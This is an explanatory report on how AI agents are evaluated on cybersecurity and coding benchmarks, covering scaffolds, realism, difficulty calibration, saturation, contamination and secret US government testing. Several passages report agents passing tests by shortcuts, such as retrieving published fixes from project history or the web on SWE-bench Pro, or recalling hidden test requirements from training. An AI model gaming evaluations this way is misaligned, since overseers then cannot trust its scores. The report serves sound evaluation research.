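# Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Cybersecurity Tasks: Realism, Difficulty and Saturation of Benchmarks

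## What these tests measure and the terms they use

Cybersecurity evaluations of AI measure how well a language model can do the work of people who break into software or protect it. Most are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically checked tasks that give different models comparable scores. AI laboratories test new models this way before release, government institutes run their own tests, and university groups and security companies write many of the task sets. The tests quickly become too easy. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quotes Stanford's 2026 AI Index: "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

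A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let someone break its security. A proof of concept is an input that shows the flaw is real, often by making the program crash. An exploit uses the flaw to give someone access or control they should not have.

### How one attempt runs

These tests nearly always evaluate an agent, which is a language model that works in steps with tools such as a command line, rather than answering once. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, turns that text into commands, runs them, returns the output and determines how much of the earlier work the model still sees. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM agents security duality* that the model is the core of an agent but only one part of it.

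A score always measures a model and its scaffold together, and the scaffold can matter a great deal. Yan, in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, describes MHBench, a test with 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines each. With the best earlier scaffold, Claude Sonnet 4 captured something of value in 3 of the 40 networks. With Incalmo, a scaffold written by MHBench's own researchers, the same model did so in 37. Incalmo has the model plan in broad steps, hands the detailed commands to helper agents, and keeps its record of the network outside the model's limited working memory. Yan concludes that the scaffold matters far more than the model. That may be too strong as a general rule, since Sonnet 4 dates from 2025 and stronger models may need less help.

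SCONE-Bench, a test on smart contracts (programs that hold and move money on a blockchain), illustrates how an attempt runs from prompt to score. Its 405 tasks are contracts that thieves robbed between 2020 and 2025. For each attempt, the evaluators start an isolated environment with a private copy of the blockchain as it stood at the time of the theft. The prompt contains the contract's source code and balances. The agent gets a command line, a file editor and 60 minutes. It reads the code, tries something, looks at the result and tries again. At the end, a grader checks the agent's balance, and the attempt succeeds if the agent has gained at least 0.1 Ether or BNB (the blockchains' currencies). The score depends only on this gain, not on the agent's method or what it wrote during the attempt.

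Other tests cap the number of steps or set a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write during one attempt. An agent graded by outcome may reach the result by a shortcut the designers never intended, so some teams have a second model read the transcript, the full record of the attempt, to confirm that the agent used the vulnerability.

### Four different jobs

"Hacking ability" covers several jobs, and a model can be good at one and poor at the next.

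- Finding a vulnerability means locating a flaw that nobody has pointed out.
- Reproducing it means writing a proof of concept for a flaw that somebody has already described.
- Exploiting it means turning the flaw into access or control.
- Repairing it means changing the code so that the flaw is gone and the software still works.

Testing only the third job, exploitation, can mislead. Yan notes that when two models score zero on it, one may have found and reproduced the flaw before getting stuck, while the other never found it. Some designers therefore give partial credit for the earlier stages. Yan also adds a stage beyond exploitation, achieving the attacker's actual goal, such as stealing data. An end-to-end evaluation requires the agent to complete every stage, from first look to final goal.

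Finding flaws is hard to test because, if every task contains one, the agent knows that there is something to find, which a working security researcher does not. SCONE-Bench avoided this problem in a separate run, in which two models searched 2,849 newly deployed contracts with no known vulnerabilities.

A repair must stop the old proof of concept from working, and the program's ordinary tests must still pass. Without the second check, an agent could pass by deleting the faulty feature, which would break the software. SWE-bench Verified, the best-known repair test, consists mostly of ordinary bugs in Python projects rather than security flaws.

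### Three formats

The oldest format is the capture-the-flag (CTF) task, which comes from human competitions. The organisers build a program with a deliberate security flaw and hide a string, the flag, where only a successful attack can reach it. Grading is simple because it only requires checking whether the agent submitted the right string. Cybench is a collection of CTF tasks.

Tests on real code instead use flaws that people have found in actual software. The evaluators rebuild the program as it was before the repair and set the agent to work on it. These tests take more effort to prepare. Each task in CVE-Bench, which uses flaws in web applications, took 5 to 24 hours of human work.

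A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an attack or a defence can run safely. The agent has to get from one machine to another, and exploiting a single flaw is seldom enough. MHBench has forty networks, of which ten were modelled by hand on real incidents, including the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax, and thirty were generated by algorithm.

### Five aspects of realism

Realism is how closely a test matches real work. A test can match it closely in one respect and poorly in another, so it helps to assess each aspect separately.

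The target is the software or network itself, which may be a toy, an old version of a real program, or something people run today. Targets also vary in size. The codebases in CyberGym, a test on past flaws in open-source projects, average about 390,000 lines, while a CTF task may come with a handful of files.

Tests also differ in the information they give the agent. Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day when it is not yet public and no repair exists, and a one-day when it is public but many systems still lack the repair. Test designers use "one-day" loosely. In CVE-Bench's one-day setting, the agent gets a short description of the flaw. Yan uses the term for the CyberGym setting in which the agent also gets the repair, a much bigger hint. Two "one-day" scores may therefore measure different things.

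Defences are anything that hinders an attacker. Operating systems and browsers have built-in protections that make flaws harder to exploit, and evaluators can switch these on or off. In ExploitGym, a test that starts from a crash, far fewer exploits worked with the protections on. Human security teams, which can notice an intruder and cut the connection, are harder to simulate, and many tests leave them out.

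A task's length matters because errors accumulate. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If it cannot recover from a mistake, it finishes the task in 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of attempts. Good results on short tasks are therefore weak evidence of how an agent will do on long ones, unless it can notice its errors and go back.

The last aspect is what counts as success. Crashing a program is less demanding than controlling it, and controlling one machine is less demanding than capturing the attacker's target. MHBench counts a trial as a success once the agent has captured one critical asset, even if the network holds dozens. The figure of 37 networks out of 40 uses this lenient standard. The researchers report separately how often the agent succeeded and what share of all the assets it captured.

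### Four ways to calibrate difficulty

A score of 60% means little until one knows how hard the tasks were. Difficulty calibration puts them on a scale.

The simplest difficulty scale is the organisers' own label, such as "easy" or "hard". Organisers usually choose the label before anyone has tried the task, and with their own contestants in mind, so one competition's "medium" can be another's "hard".

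Human solving times are a firmer measure of difficulty. For competition tasks, the usual figure is the first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took. In Cybench, first solve times range from 2 minutes to 25 hours. Evaluators can compare times across competitions and use them to compute a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model completes with a stated probability such as 50%. But a first solve time is the best result among many teams, so it understates how long a typical professional would need. Tasks that no team solved have no first solve time, so the hardest tasks may be missing from the scale.

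When nobody has timed a human on a task, evaluators ask experts to estimate how long it would take. This is often the only option for tasks that take several days, because timing them is expensive. The estimates can be far off, and an expert who already knows the solution is likely to guess too low.

The fourth scale is money. Many companies pay bounties to outsiders who report flaws. Each of the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench, for instance, fell under a Google programme that pays $10,000 for the first working exploit. A bounty is evidence that somebody wanted the finding, which a puzzle can't provide. But it is a poor measure of difficulty, because the price also depends on how much damage the company fears. SCONE-Bench's main measure, the simulated dollars an agent steals, tracks difficulty even less closely, because a simple flaw in a contract that holds a lot of money counts for more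 than a subtle flaw in one that holds little.

### Attempts, ceilings and saturation

Scores also depend on how many attempts the agent gets at each task. Pass@1 is the success rate with one attempt, and pass@k is the share of tasks solved in at least one of k attempts. For example, suppose two models take a test with ten tasks. Model A always solves one task and never solves the rest. Model B has a 20% chance of solving each of five tasks on any given attempt, and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 10%. With ten attempts per task, model A stays at 10%. Model B has a chance of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, about 89%, of solving each of its five tasks at least once, so its pass@10 is about 45%.

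Pass@k is the relevant measure for an attacker who can retry unnoticed, and pass@1 is relevant when the first failure sets off an alarm. Published headline figures mix the two. SCONE-Bench's figure of 207 out of 405 contracts pools ten models and takes the best of eight attempts, so it is not the score of any single model.

Contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data, can raise a score without any gain in skill. All 405 SCONE-Bench thefts are documented online, so a further test used 20 contracts that thieves robbed after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of them. Memory of old reports cannot explain that result, though the sample is small.

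A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the achievable maximum that it no longer separates them. The achievable maximum is the score a perfect solver would get, and it is often below 100% because some tasks are impossible as set or have a grader that rejects correct answers. If 6 tasks in 100 are faulty, the achievable maximum is 94%. A model that scores 92% can then gain two more points. A model that scores 97% must have passed some of the faulty tasks, which suggests a leak or a shortcut.

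Even before models reach a benchmark's maximum score, chance makes their scores hard to compare. On a 40-task test, a model with a true success rate of 90% has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 40), or almost five percentage points. A two-task gap between two such models could easily be luck.

How much a claim of saturation shows depends on who makes it and which agents it covers. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his company's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 it considered those tests "totally saturated". Armadin sells AI-driven attack testing, and its agents relied on extra training and human expertise. His account is evidence of what a specialist team can get out of a model, but it does not establish that ordinary models on standard scaffolds had saturated the benchmarks.

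### Who relies on the results

The large laboratories have written safety frameworks that set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards a model needs once it reaches them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a "High" level for cybersecurity. Under these frameworks, benchmarks are mainly useful for ruling out dangerous capability, because a low score on a good test is a reason to think that a model is below the level. Once models reach the top of the test, it can no longer be used this way, and the laboratory has to find a harder one or assume that the model has reached the level.

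Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models by agreement with their developers, often before release, and publishes some of its findings. It cannot block a release. Its nearest American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, CAISI compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with its rivals using nine public benchmarks, some of them on cybersecurity, and one internal test.

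The United States has since added a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set it up. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers would give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing.

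On 3 August a White House official said that the framework had been complete by the deadline but did not say whether the benchmark was ready, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The companies that met officials that week agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) explains that the arrangement does not cover open models, which anyone can download. The benchmark and the threshold are classified, and the administration has also kept the unclassified framework private. In September a records lawsuit by Protect Democracy produced 132 pages, nearly all blacked out, which Marcus published in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's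 *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026).

Secrecy keeps such a test's tasks out of training data and prevents a developer from tuning a model to score just under the threshold. But outsiders then cannot judge the test's realism, difficulty or saturation, even though a model's release may depend on the result.

How much depends on the classified benchmark is disputed. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier*, by the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. Its main evidence is that in June the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and that OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Both events came before the benchmark was due, so they are evidence that officials are willing to intervene, but not evidence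 about the test. On 6 December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. It does not connect those decisions to the classified benchmark. Two days later the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs to*).

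## SWE-bench Verified: repairing real Python projects

Most of the 500 repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified have nothing to do with security, but laboratories report scores on it beside their cyber results. OpenAI has also used it under its Preparedness Framework to track how well models work on their own. Researchers have documented its decline better than that of any other benchmark.

### How a bug report becomes a task

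Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues released the original SWE-bench in 2023. They took its tasks from GitHub, a website where open-source projects keep their code. Users report bugs or request changes there by filing issues. A contributor can then propose new code in a pull request, which the project's maintainers merge into the main code if they accept it.

Each task comes from a merged pull request that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. The agent gets the project's code as it was before the merge, along with the text of the issue, and has to edit the code to fix the problem. It does not see the human fix, known as the gold patch.

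Two sets of hidden tests then grade the edited code, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the human fix is applied, so they check whether the agent has solved the problem. Tests in the second set pass before and after the fix, so they check whether the agent has broken anything else. The agent gets credit only if its code passes every test in both sets.

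The first set is the weaker one because it comes from the same pull request as the fix and can depend on decisions that are not in the issue. In one task from the original SWE-bench, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reported that an option had no effect. The maintainers decided to phase the option out and agreed on a warning for anyone who still used it. The hidden test requires that exact warning, so an agent would fail if it made the option work or worded the warning differently.

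### From 1,699 problems to 500

OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's creators and 93 Python developers to remove such tasks. Three developers reviewed each of 1,699 randomly chosen problems and rated, from 0 to 3, how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI dropped a problem if any of the three gave a 2 or a 3.

Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the problems for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. With other defects included, the filter removed 68.3% of the problems and left about 540. OpenAI built the final set of 500 by keeping as many as possible of the problems that would take more than an hour, then choosing the rest at random.

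GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. Scores also rose among tasks with the same difficulty rating, which suggests that the filter had mostly removed faulty tasks rather than hard ones.

### Mostly short jobs

The reviewers also estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that the reviewers rated 39% of the tasks at under 15 minutes, 52% at 15 minutes to an hour, and only three tasks at more than four hours. The human fixes are correspondingly small, averaging 5 changed lines in the shortest group, 14 in the next, and 50 in the group rated at one to four hours.

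The estimates assume an engineer who already knows the project, and they may be too low. Engineers working with the evaluator METR took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes to complete four of the tasks rated under 15 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct the scale, and Brand and Denain point out that nobody recorded how well those engineers knew the code.

Even if the true times are twice as long, most of the tasks are still small jobs. Only 45 of the 500 are rated above one hour, so a model could score 91% without completing any of those 45.

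The target is realistic because the code and bug reports are real. But the web framework Django supplies nearly half of the tasks, and five of the twelve projects supply over 80%. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. The filter also removed vague reports, which working engineers routinely have to handle. Some of the remaining reports include a suggested fix, which Brand and Denain don't count as a defect because real bug reports often include one.

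### From 33% to 97% in two years

In August 2024, OpenAI's best result with GPT-4o was 33.2%, among the public scaffolds it tried. By November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 80.9%, according to There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*, a list of results mostly reported by developers. Progress then seemed to stop, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring 80.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 80.6% in February 2026.

The plateau had ended by April 2026, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported a score of 93.9%. The highest score on the *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard run by Vals AI, an independent testing company, is 97.0%, for Claude Opus 5 on 1 September 2026. Vals AI has since archived the test as saturated and no longer runs it on new models.

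A score of 97% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 0.6 points, or three tasks, and seven models score 95% or more.

Vals AI also reports scores by estimated difficulty, which are better evidence of saturation than the totals. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, solved 83% of the tasks rated under 15 minutes, 67% of those rated at up to an hour and 31% of those rated at one to four hours. We would expect this decline if difficulty determined the outcome. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved all 45 tasks rated above an hour and failed only on shorter ones, so the amount of work required probably did not cause its failures.

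### How much the scaffold adds

Scores from different testers are hard to line up, because each tester chooses its own scaffold and settings. Vals AI gives every model the same minimal scaffold, with a command line as the only tool. Its scores are lower than the developers' own for all five of these models:

| Model | Developer's score | Vals AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 76.4% |
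| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 78.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 78.8% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 80.4% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | 82.0% |

The first four models are within half a point of each other in the developers' figures, but ten points apart and in a different order in Vals AI's. The scaffold may not explain the whole difference, since developers may also allow more reasoning or average several runs.

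In the benchmark's early days, the scaffold could greatly change a model's score. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4 scored between 2.7% and 28.3% on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the original benchmark, depending on the scaffold. Newer models seem to depend less on the scaffold. Vals AI measured GPT-5.5 at 82.6% with the minimal scaffold and 76.4% with Codex, OpenAI's coding product. Claude Opus 4.8 also did slightly better with the minimal scaffold than with Anthropic's Claude Code. These results do not fit Yan's view that the scaffold matters far more than the model.

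A tester can also change the scores it reports by improving its setup. On 12 February 2026 the research group Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits, and reran the main models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* calls the resulting improvement significant but gives no before-and-after figures. Because all three changed at once, nobody can tell how much the scaffold contributed. The default chart now leaves out the older results so that readers don't mistake the upgrade for progress in the models.

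### OpenAI's audit of the tests

The plateau at about 81% led OpenAI to ask whether the models' limitations caused the remaining failures. In February 2026, it published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* and stopped reporting scores on the test.

The audit covered 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported. They found that 59.4% of these tasks had flaws serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible, even for a perfect programmer.

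- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, or 49, the tests were too narrow. They demanded one particular way of writing the solution and rejected others that worked.
- In 18.8%, or 26, the tests were too wide. They checked for things that the task description did not ask for.
- The other 5.1%, or 7, had various other problems.

One of the narrow cases comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user asked for its diagram generator to use type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The human fix added a function named "get_annotation", and the hidden tests load that function by name, but the name doesn't appear in the issue. An agent could do everything the user asked and still fail because it gave its function a different name.

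The tests for one task from the mathematics library SymPy are too broad. The original pull request fixed three separate bugs in one function, and the tests check all three, but the task describes only one.

The 59.4% figure corresponds to 82 of the 138 audited tasks. If no model could pass any of those 82, a rough estimate of the maximum score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The audit did not cover the other 362 tasks, but o3 solved them consistently, so they are clearly passable.

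An earlier review by Brand and Denain was more lenient, estimating that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was faulty, which would put the maximum score at 90% to 95%. They based this on 85 tasks that none of the five leading agents of mid-2025 had solved, of which they examined 40 by hand and judged 14 invalid. The two reviews used different pools of tasks, and reviewers can reasonably disagree about how much an engineer should be able to infer from the surrounding code.

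### Models that remember the answers

The audit also found contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One, from Django, requires a new parameter called "edit_only", which the task description does not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 and a prediction that the hidden tests would check for it.

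To see how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every task, for 15 turns each. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and the human fix from the task's ID alone. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that one fix had changed and quoted verbatim a comment from the deleted code. GPT-5.2 produced another fix from a one-line hint. Because GPT-5 could see the answers while it asked, another model checked the most serious cases to make sure it had not revealed too much.

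This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the solutions in training. The evidence that this raised their scores is weaker, because OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model had memorized, and a model that can reproduce a fix might also have been able to work it out.

To check its Mythos Preview results for memorised solutions, Anthropic had a second model estimate how likely it was that each patch came from memory, then recalculated the scores without the suspicious ones. The results held up however strict the filter was, according to *Section 6*, an unofficial summary of that part of the system card. Word-for-word recall is therefore unlikely to explain the whole jump to 93.9%. But a filter that looks for copied code could miss a case like "edit_only", where the model writes its own code and remembers only the name that the tests require.

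### What a score above 84% means

Claude Opus 5's score of 97% means it passed 485 of the 500 tasks. Even if it passed all 418 tasks presumed sound, it must also have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers called flawed. It could have done so in several ways.

A model that passes such a task may have memorized the hidden requirement, as GPT-5.2 did, or guessed it. In the pylint task, the tests load "get_annotation" together with an existing function called "get_visibility", so a model that follows the file's naming style has a fair chance of picking the right name. In the SymPy task, a thorough agent might find and fix the other two bugs unasked. The model may also have found the answer in the project's later history, if that was still in its working environment. Epoch AI deletes that history and cuts off the network to prevent this. Vals AI describes its environments as isolated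 but does not mention deleting the history.

The reviewers may also have been too strict, since a very good model could still solve an "extremely difficult" task. Even so, 97% is above the range implied by Brand and Denain's milder estimate. Most of a model's gains above about 84% therefore come from meeting requirements that the task description left out, so they are weak evidence that it has become better at repairing software.

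The lower part of the scale is more informative. Brand and Denain expected saturation to be strong evidence that models can independently fix small and medium-sized bugs in Python projects. Contamination weakens that evidence, especially for Django and other famous projects, but it seems unlikely to explain most of the rise from 33%.

### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

A patch can pass every test and still be bad code. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often this happens. Four maintainers from three of the twelve projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's issues. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, and METR did not tell them which patches were AI-written.

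The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had merged all of them. Maintainers evidently disagree with each other, or with their predecessors, about what is good enough. METR corrects for this by dividing every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this correction, the maintainers' scores for the models were still 24.2 percentage points lower on average than the automatic grader's. The gap was 34.9 points without the correction. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the bug, which the hidden tests should have caught.

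METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor normally gets comments and revises. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The review was also somewhat artificial, because the issues were old, the maintainers could not run the projects' automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. All the AI patches came from one scaffold, and newer models may do better.

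The gap also depends on the reviewer. It was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest, where one person did all the reviewing. METR found signs that models were improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the tests, but calls this weak evidence. The difference in pace was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included only models that were the best of their time.

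One of METR's figures seems to contradict OpenAI's audit, which found unfair tests or descriptions in 59.4% of the tasks it examined. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. To check this, it showed maintainers 31 failed patches for 27 issues and found that the grader had rejected a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%).

Chance can explain only part of this difference. With one case in 27, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 19%, still far below 59%. The choice of cases matters more. OpenAI picked the tasks that a strong model kept failing, and unfair tests are concentrated among such tasks. METR's 27 issues were left over from a pilot and a later check, and came from three projects, none of which was Django, SymPy or pylint.

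The two teams also measured different things: OpenAI checked whether a task's tests would reject some correct solutions, while METR checked whether a particular rejected patch was good enough to merge. If a task has an unfair test but the agent's patch was bad anyway, OpenAI counts the task as flawed and METR counts the patch as correctly graded. Since METR's maintainers turned down a third of the human patches, they would probably have turned down some working AI patches too. Both figures can therefore be right. But if unfair tests are as common as OpenAI found, METR's assumption led it to count some acceptable patches as failures, and the true gap is somewhat smaller than 24 points.

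### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test by the data company Scale AI. SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The reference solutions average 107 lines of code in four files, so the typical task is several times larger than in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had also found fewer signs of memorised solutions, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

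Within a few months, two audits found serious faults in SWE-bench Pro. In the first, in May 2026, Datacurve reported that the benchmark's graders had produced 8% false positives (wrong solutions that passed) and 25% false negatives (correct solutions that failed). Both percentages appear to be shares of all attempts, since VentureBeat put the total at roughly a third of the attempts that Datacurve reviewed. Datacurve had a commercial reason to find fault because it was launching a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, but OpenAI, which had recommended SWE-bench Pro, soon reached a similar conclusion.

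OpenAI's audit, published by July 2026, began with an automatic filter that flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five human engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and their reviews identified 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

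The best score on the public tasks had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The achievable maximum is harder to estimate here than for SWE-bench Verified, because some of the flaws make a task easier. An incomplete solution can pass when the tests check too little. The agents found this flaw in 4.1% of the tasks and the engineers in 9.4%. If all the other broken tasks were impossible, the maximum would be about 77% by the agents' count and about 75% by the engineers'. The best score is above both, so models were already passing some of the tasks assumed to be impossible.

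In June 2026 the makers of the coding tool Cursor examined the successful attempts of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of them, according to Hyrax (2026), the agent had retrieved the published fix from the project's history or the web. These attempts accounted for about 55 points of the model's 87.1% score, but when Cursor blocked both routes, the score fell only 14 points, to 73.0%. The model could apparently solve most of those tasks without retrieving the fix, although it may have remembered some fixes from training.

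Scale AI released a checked version of SWE-bench Pro with 642 public tasks on 22 September 2026, according to Morph, a vendor of coding tools. The new version has 89 fewer public tasks than before, although OpenAI's lower count of broken tasks was 200. Scale AI may have repaired the others or may disagree that they were broken. Claude Opus 5.5, released the same day, scored 89.9% on SWE-bench Pro, according to its developer.

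### FrontierCode

FrontierCode is designed to measure whether a project's maintainer would merge a change, which METR found the automatic grader does not capture. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents it as the first benchmark to do so. Lu, Pan and colleagues work at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of open-source projects wrote the grading criteria, which cover code quality as well as correctness.

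The second version came out in October 2026. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes larger tasks from more projects, now including security patches. A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets. A result of 45% therefore does not mean that maintainers would merge 45% of the model's changes.

At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison.

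For now the test separates models well. Six models that Cognition compared scored between 47.0% and 54.6% on the previous version, FrontierCode 1.1, and between 23.9% and 45.5% on version 2.0. It is uncertain how far scores can rise above 49.1%, because the achievable maximum may be well below 100%. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged, and criteria written by maintainers could be just as hard for a good human programmer to satisfy in full.

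## Cybench: competition puzzles timed against human teams

Cybench measures how well an agent can exploit flaws, rather than repair them as in SWE-bench Verified. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) takes 40 tasks from capture-the-flag competitions and rates each by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. In August 2024, the best of eight models solved 17.5% of the tasks. By April 2026, an Anthropic model had solved every task the company ran, on every attempt.

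### Where the tasks come from

Two similar benchmarks are easier than Cybench. InterCode-CTF (2023) takes its tasks from picoCTF, a competition that Carnegie Mellon University runs for high-school students. The benchmark's creators needed only 3.5 minutes on average to solve a task. NYU CTF Bench (2024) draws on CSAW, a university-level competition that students at New York University organise. Both benchmarks rate difficulty by the points that the competition organisers assigned before anyone had competed.

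Each collection also depends on a single competition, so many of its tasks are old enough to appear in training data. NYU CTF Bench reported that Claude 3 beat the median human score in CSAW's 2022 finals but scored no points in the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended. Memorisation could explain the difference, although the 2023 tasks may just have been harder.

Zhang and colleagues took 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024: HackTheBox's Cyber Apocalypse, SekaiCTF, GlacierCTF and Hong Kong's HKCERT contest. Nearly half of the tasks were released after December 2023, too late to be in the training data of any model they tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

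The tasks fall into six categories: cryptography, web security, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), forensics (recovering evidence from files and logs), exploitation of faulty programs, and miscellaneous. Zhang and colleagues wrote a solution script for each task, and an automatic check runs the scripts to confirm that every task still works. Unlike on SWE-bench Verified, a score of 100% should therefore be achievable, provided the evaluator sets everything up correctly.

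### Partial credit by subtask

A typical task is small. MOTP, from the Hong Kong contest, is a website whose login page asks for one-time passwords. The agent gets a copy of the site's code, which consists of eight files and contains a dummy flag. It has to get the real flag from a separate server, and scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it does not.

In 2024 most attempts ended in 0, which revealed nothing about how far the agent had got. Zhang and colleagues therefore broke each task into subtasks, a series of questions that lead up to the flag. For MOTP, the first two ask which file contains the login details and which contains the flaw. This gives three scores:

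- Unguided performance is the share of flags the agent finds without seeing any of the questions.
- Subtask-guided performance is the share of flags it finds after working through the questions.
- Subtask performance is the average share of questions it answers correctly, counting the flag as the last question.

In one run on MOTP, GPT-4o correctly answered four of the five questions, including the flag, but named the wrong file as the one with the flaw. That run scores 1 on subtask-guided performance and 0.8 on subtask performance.

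### The results in 2024

Zhang and colleagues gave each model one attempt per task, with at most 15 steps. The scaffold kept only the original prompt and the last three steps in the model's memory.

| Model | Flags found unguided, out of 40 | Subtask performance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 36.8% |
| o1-preview | 4 | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 20.5% |
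| Mixtral 8x22B | 3 | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 8.2% |

Partial credit reveals differences between models that don't show up in the number of flags found. Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro found the same number of flags, but Llama answered nearly twice as many of the subtask questions. Partial credit also changes the order at the top, since o1-preview had the highest subtask score but found three fewer flags than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

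But the questions are also hints, so subtask performance does not measure what an agent would achieve without help. The hints also did not reliably improve results. With them, GPT-4o went from five flags to seven, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from seven to six. Agents had only five steps for each question, which may have offset some of the benefit.

Zhang and colleagues also tried four scaffolds with the two strongest models, this time counting the best of three attempts. Both models found seven flags with the standard scaffold. With a fully interactive terminal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found eight and GPT-4o found four. The researchers concluded that the effect of a scaffold depends on the model, though the evidence for Claude is a single extra task.

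### What first solve time captures

Cybench's first solve times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. They come from real competitions, so researchers can use them to check organisers' difficulty labels. Zhang and colleagues judged one of the tasks rated hardest in NYU CTF Bench to be comparable to a Cybench task with a first solve time of 45 minutes, far from the hardest in Cybench.

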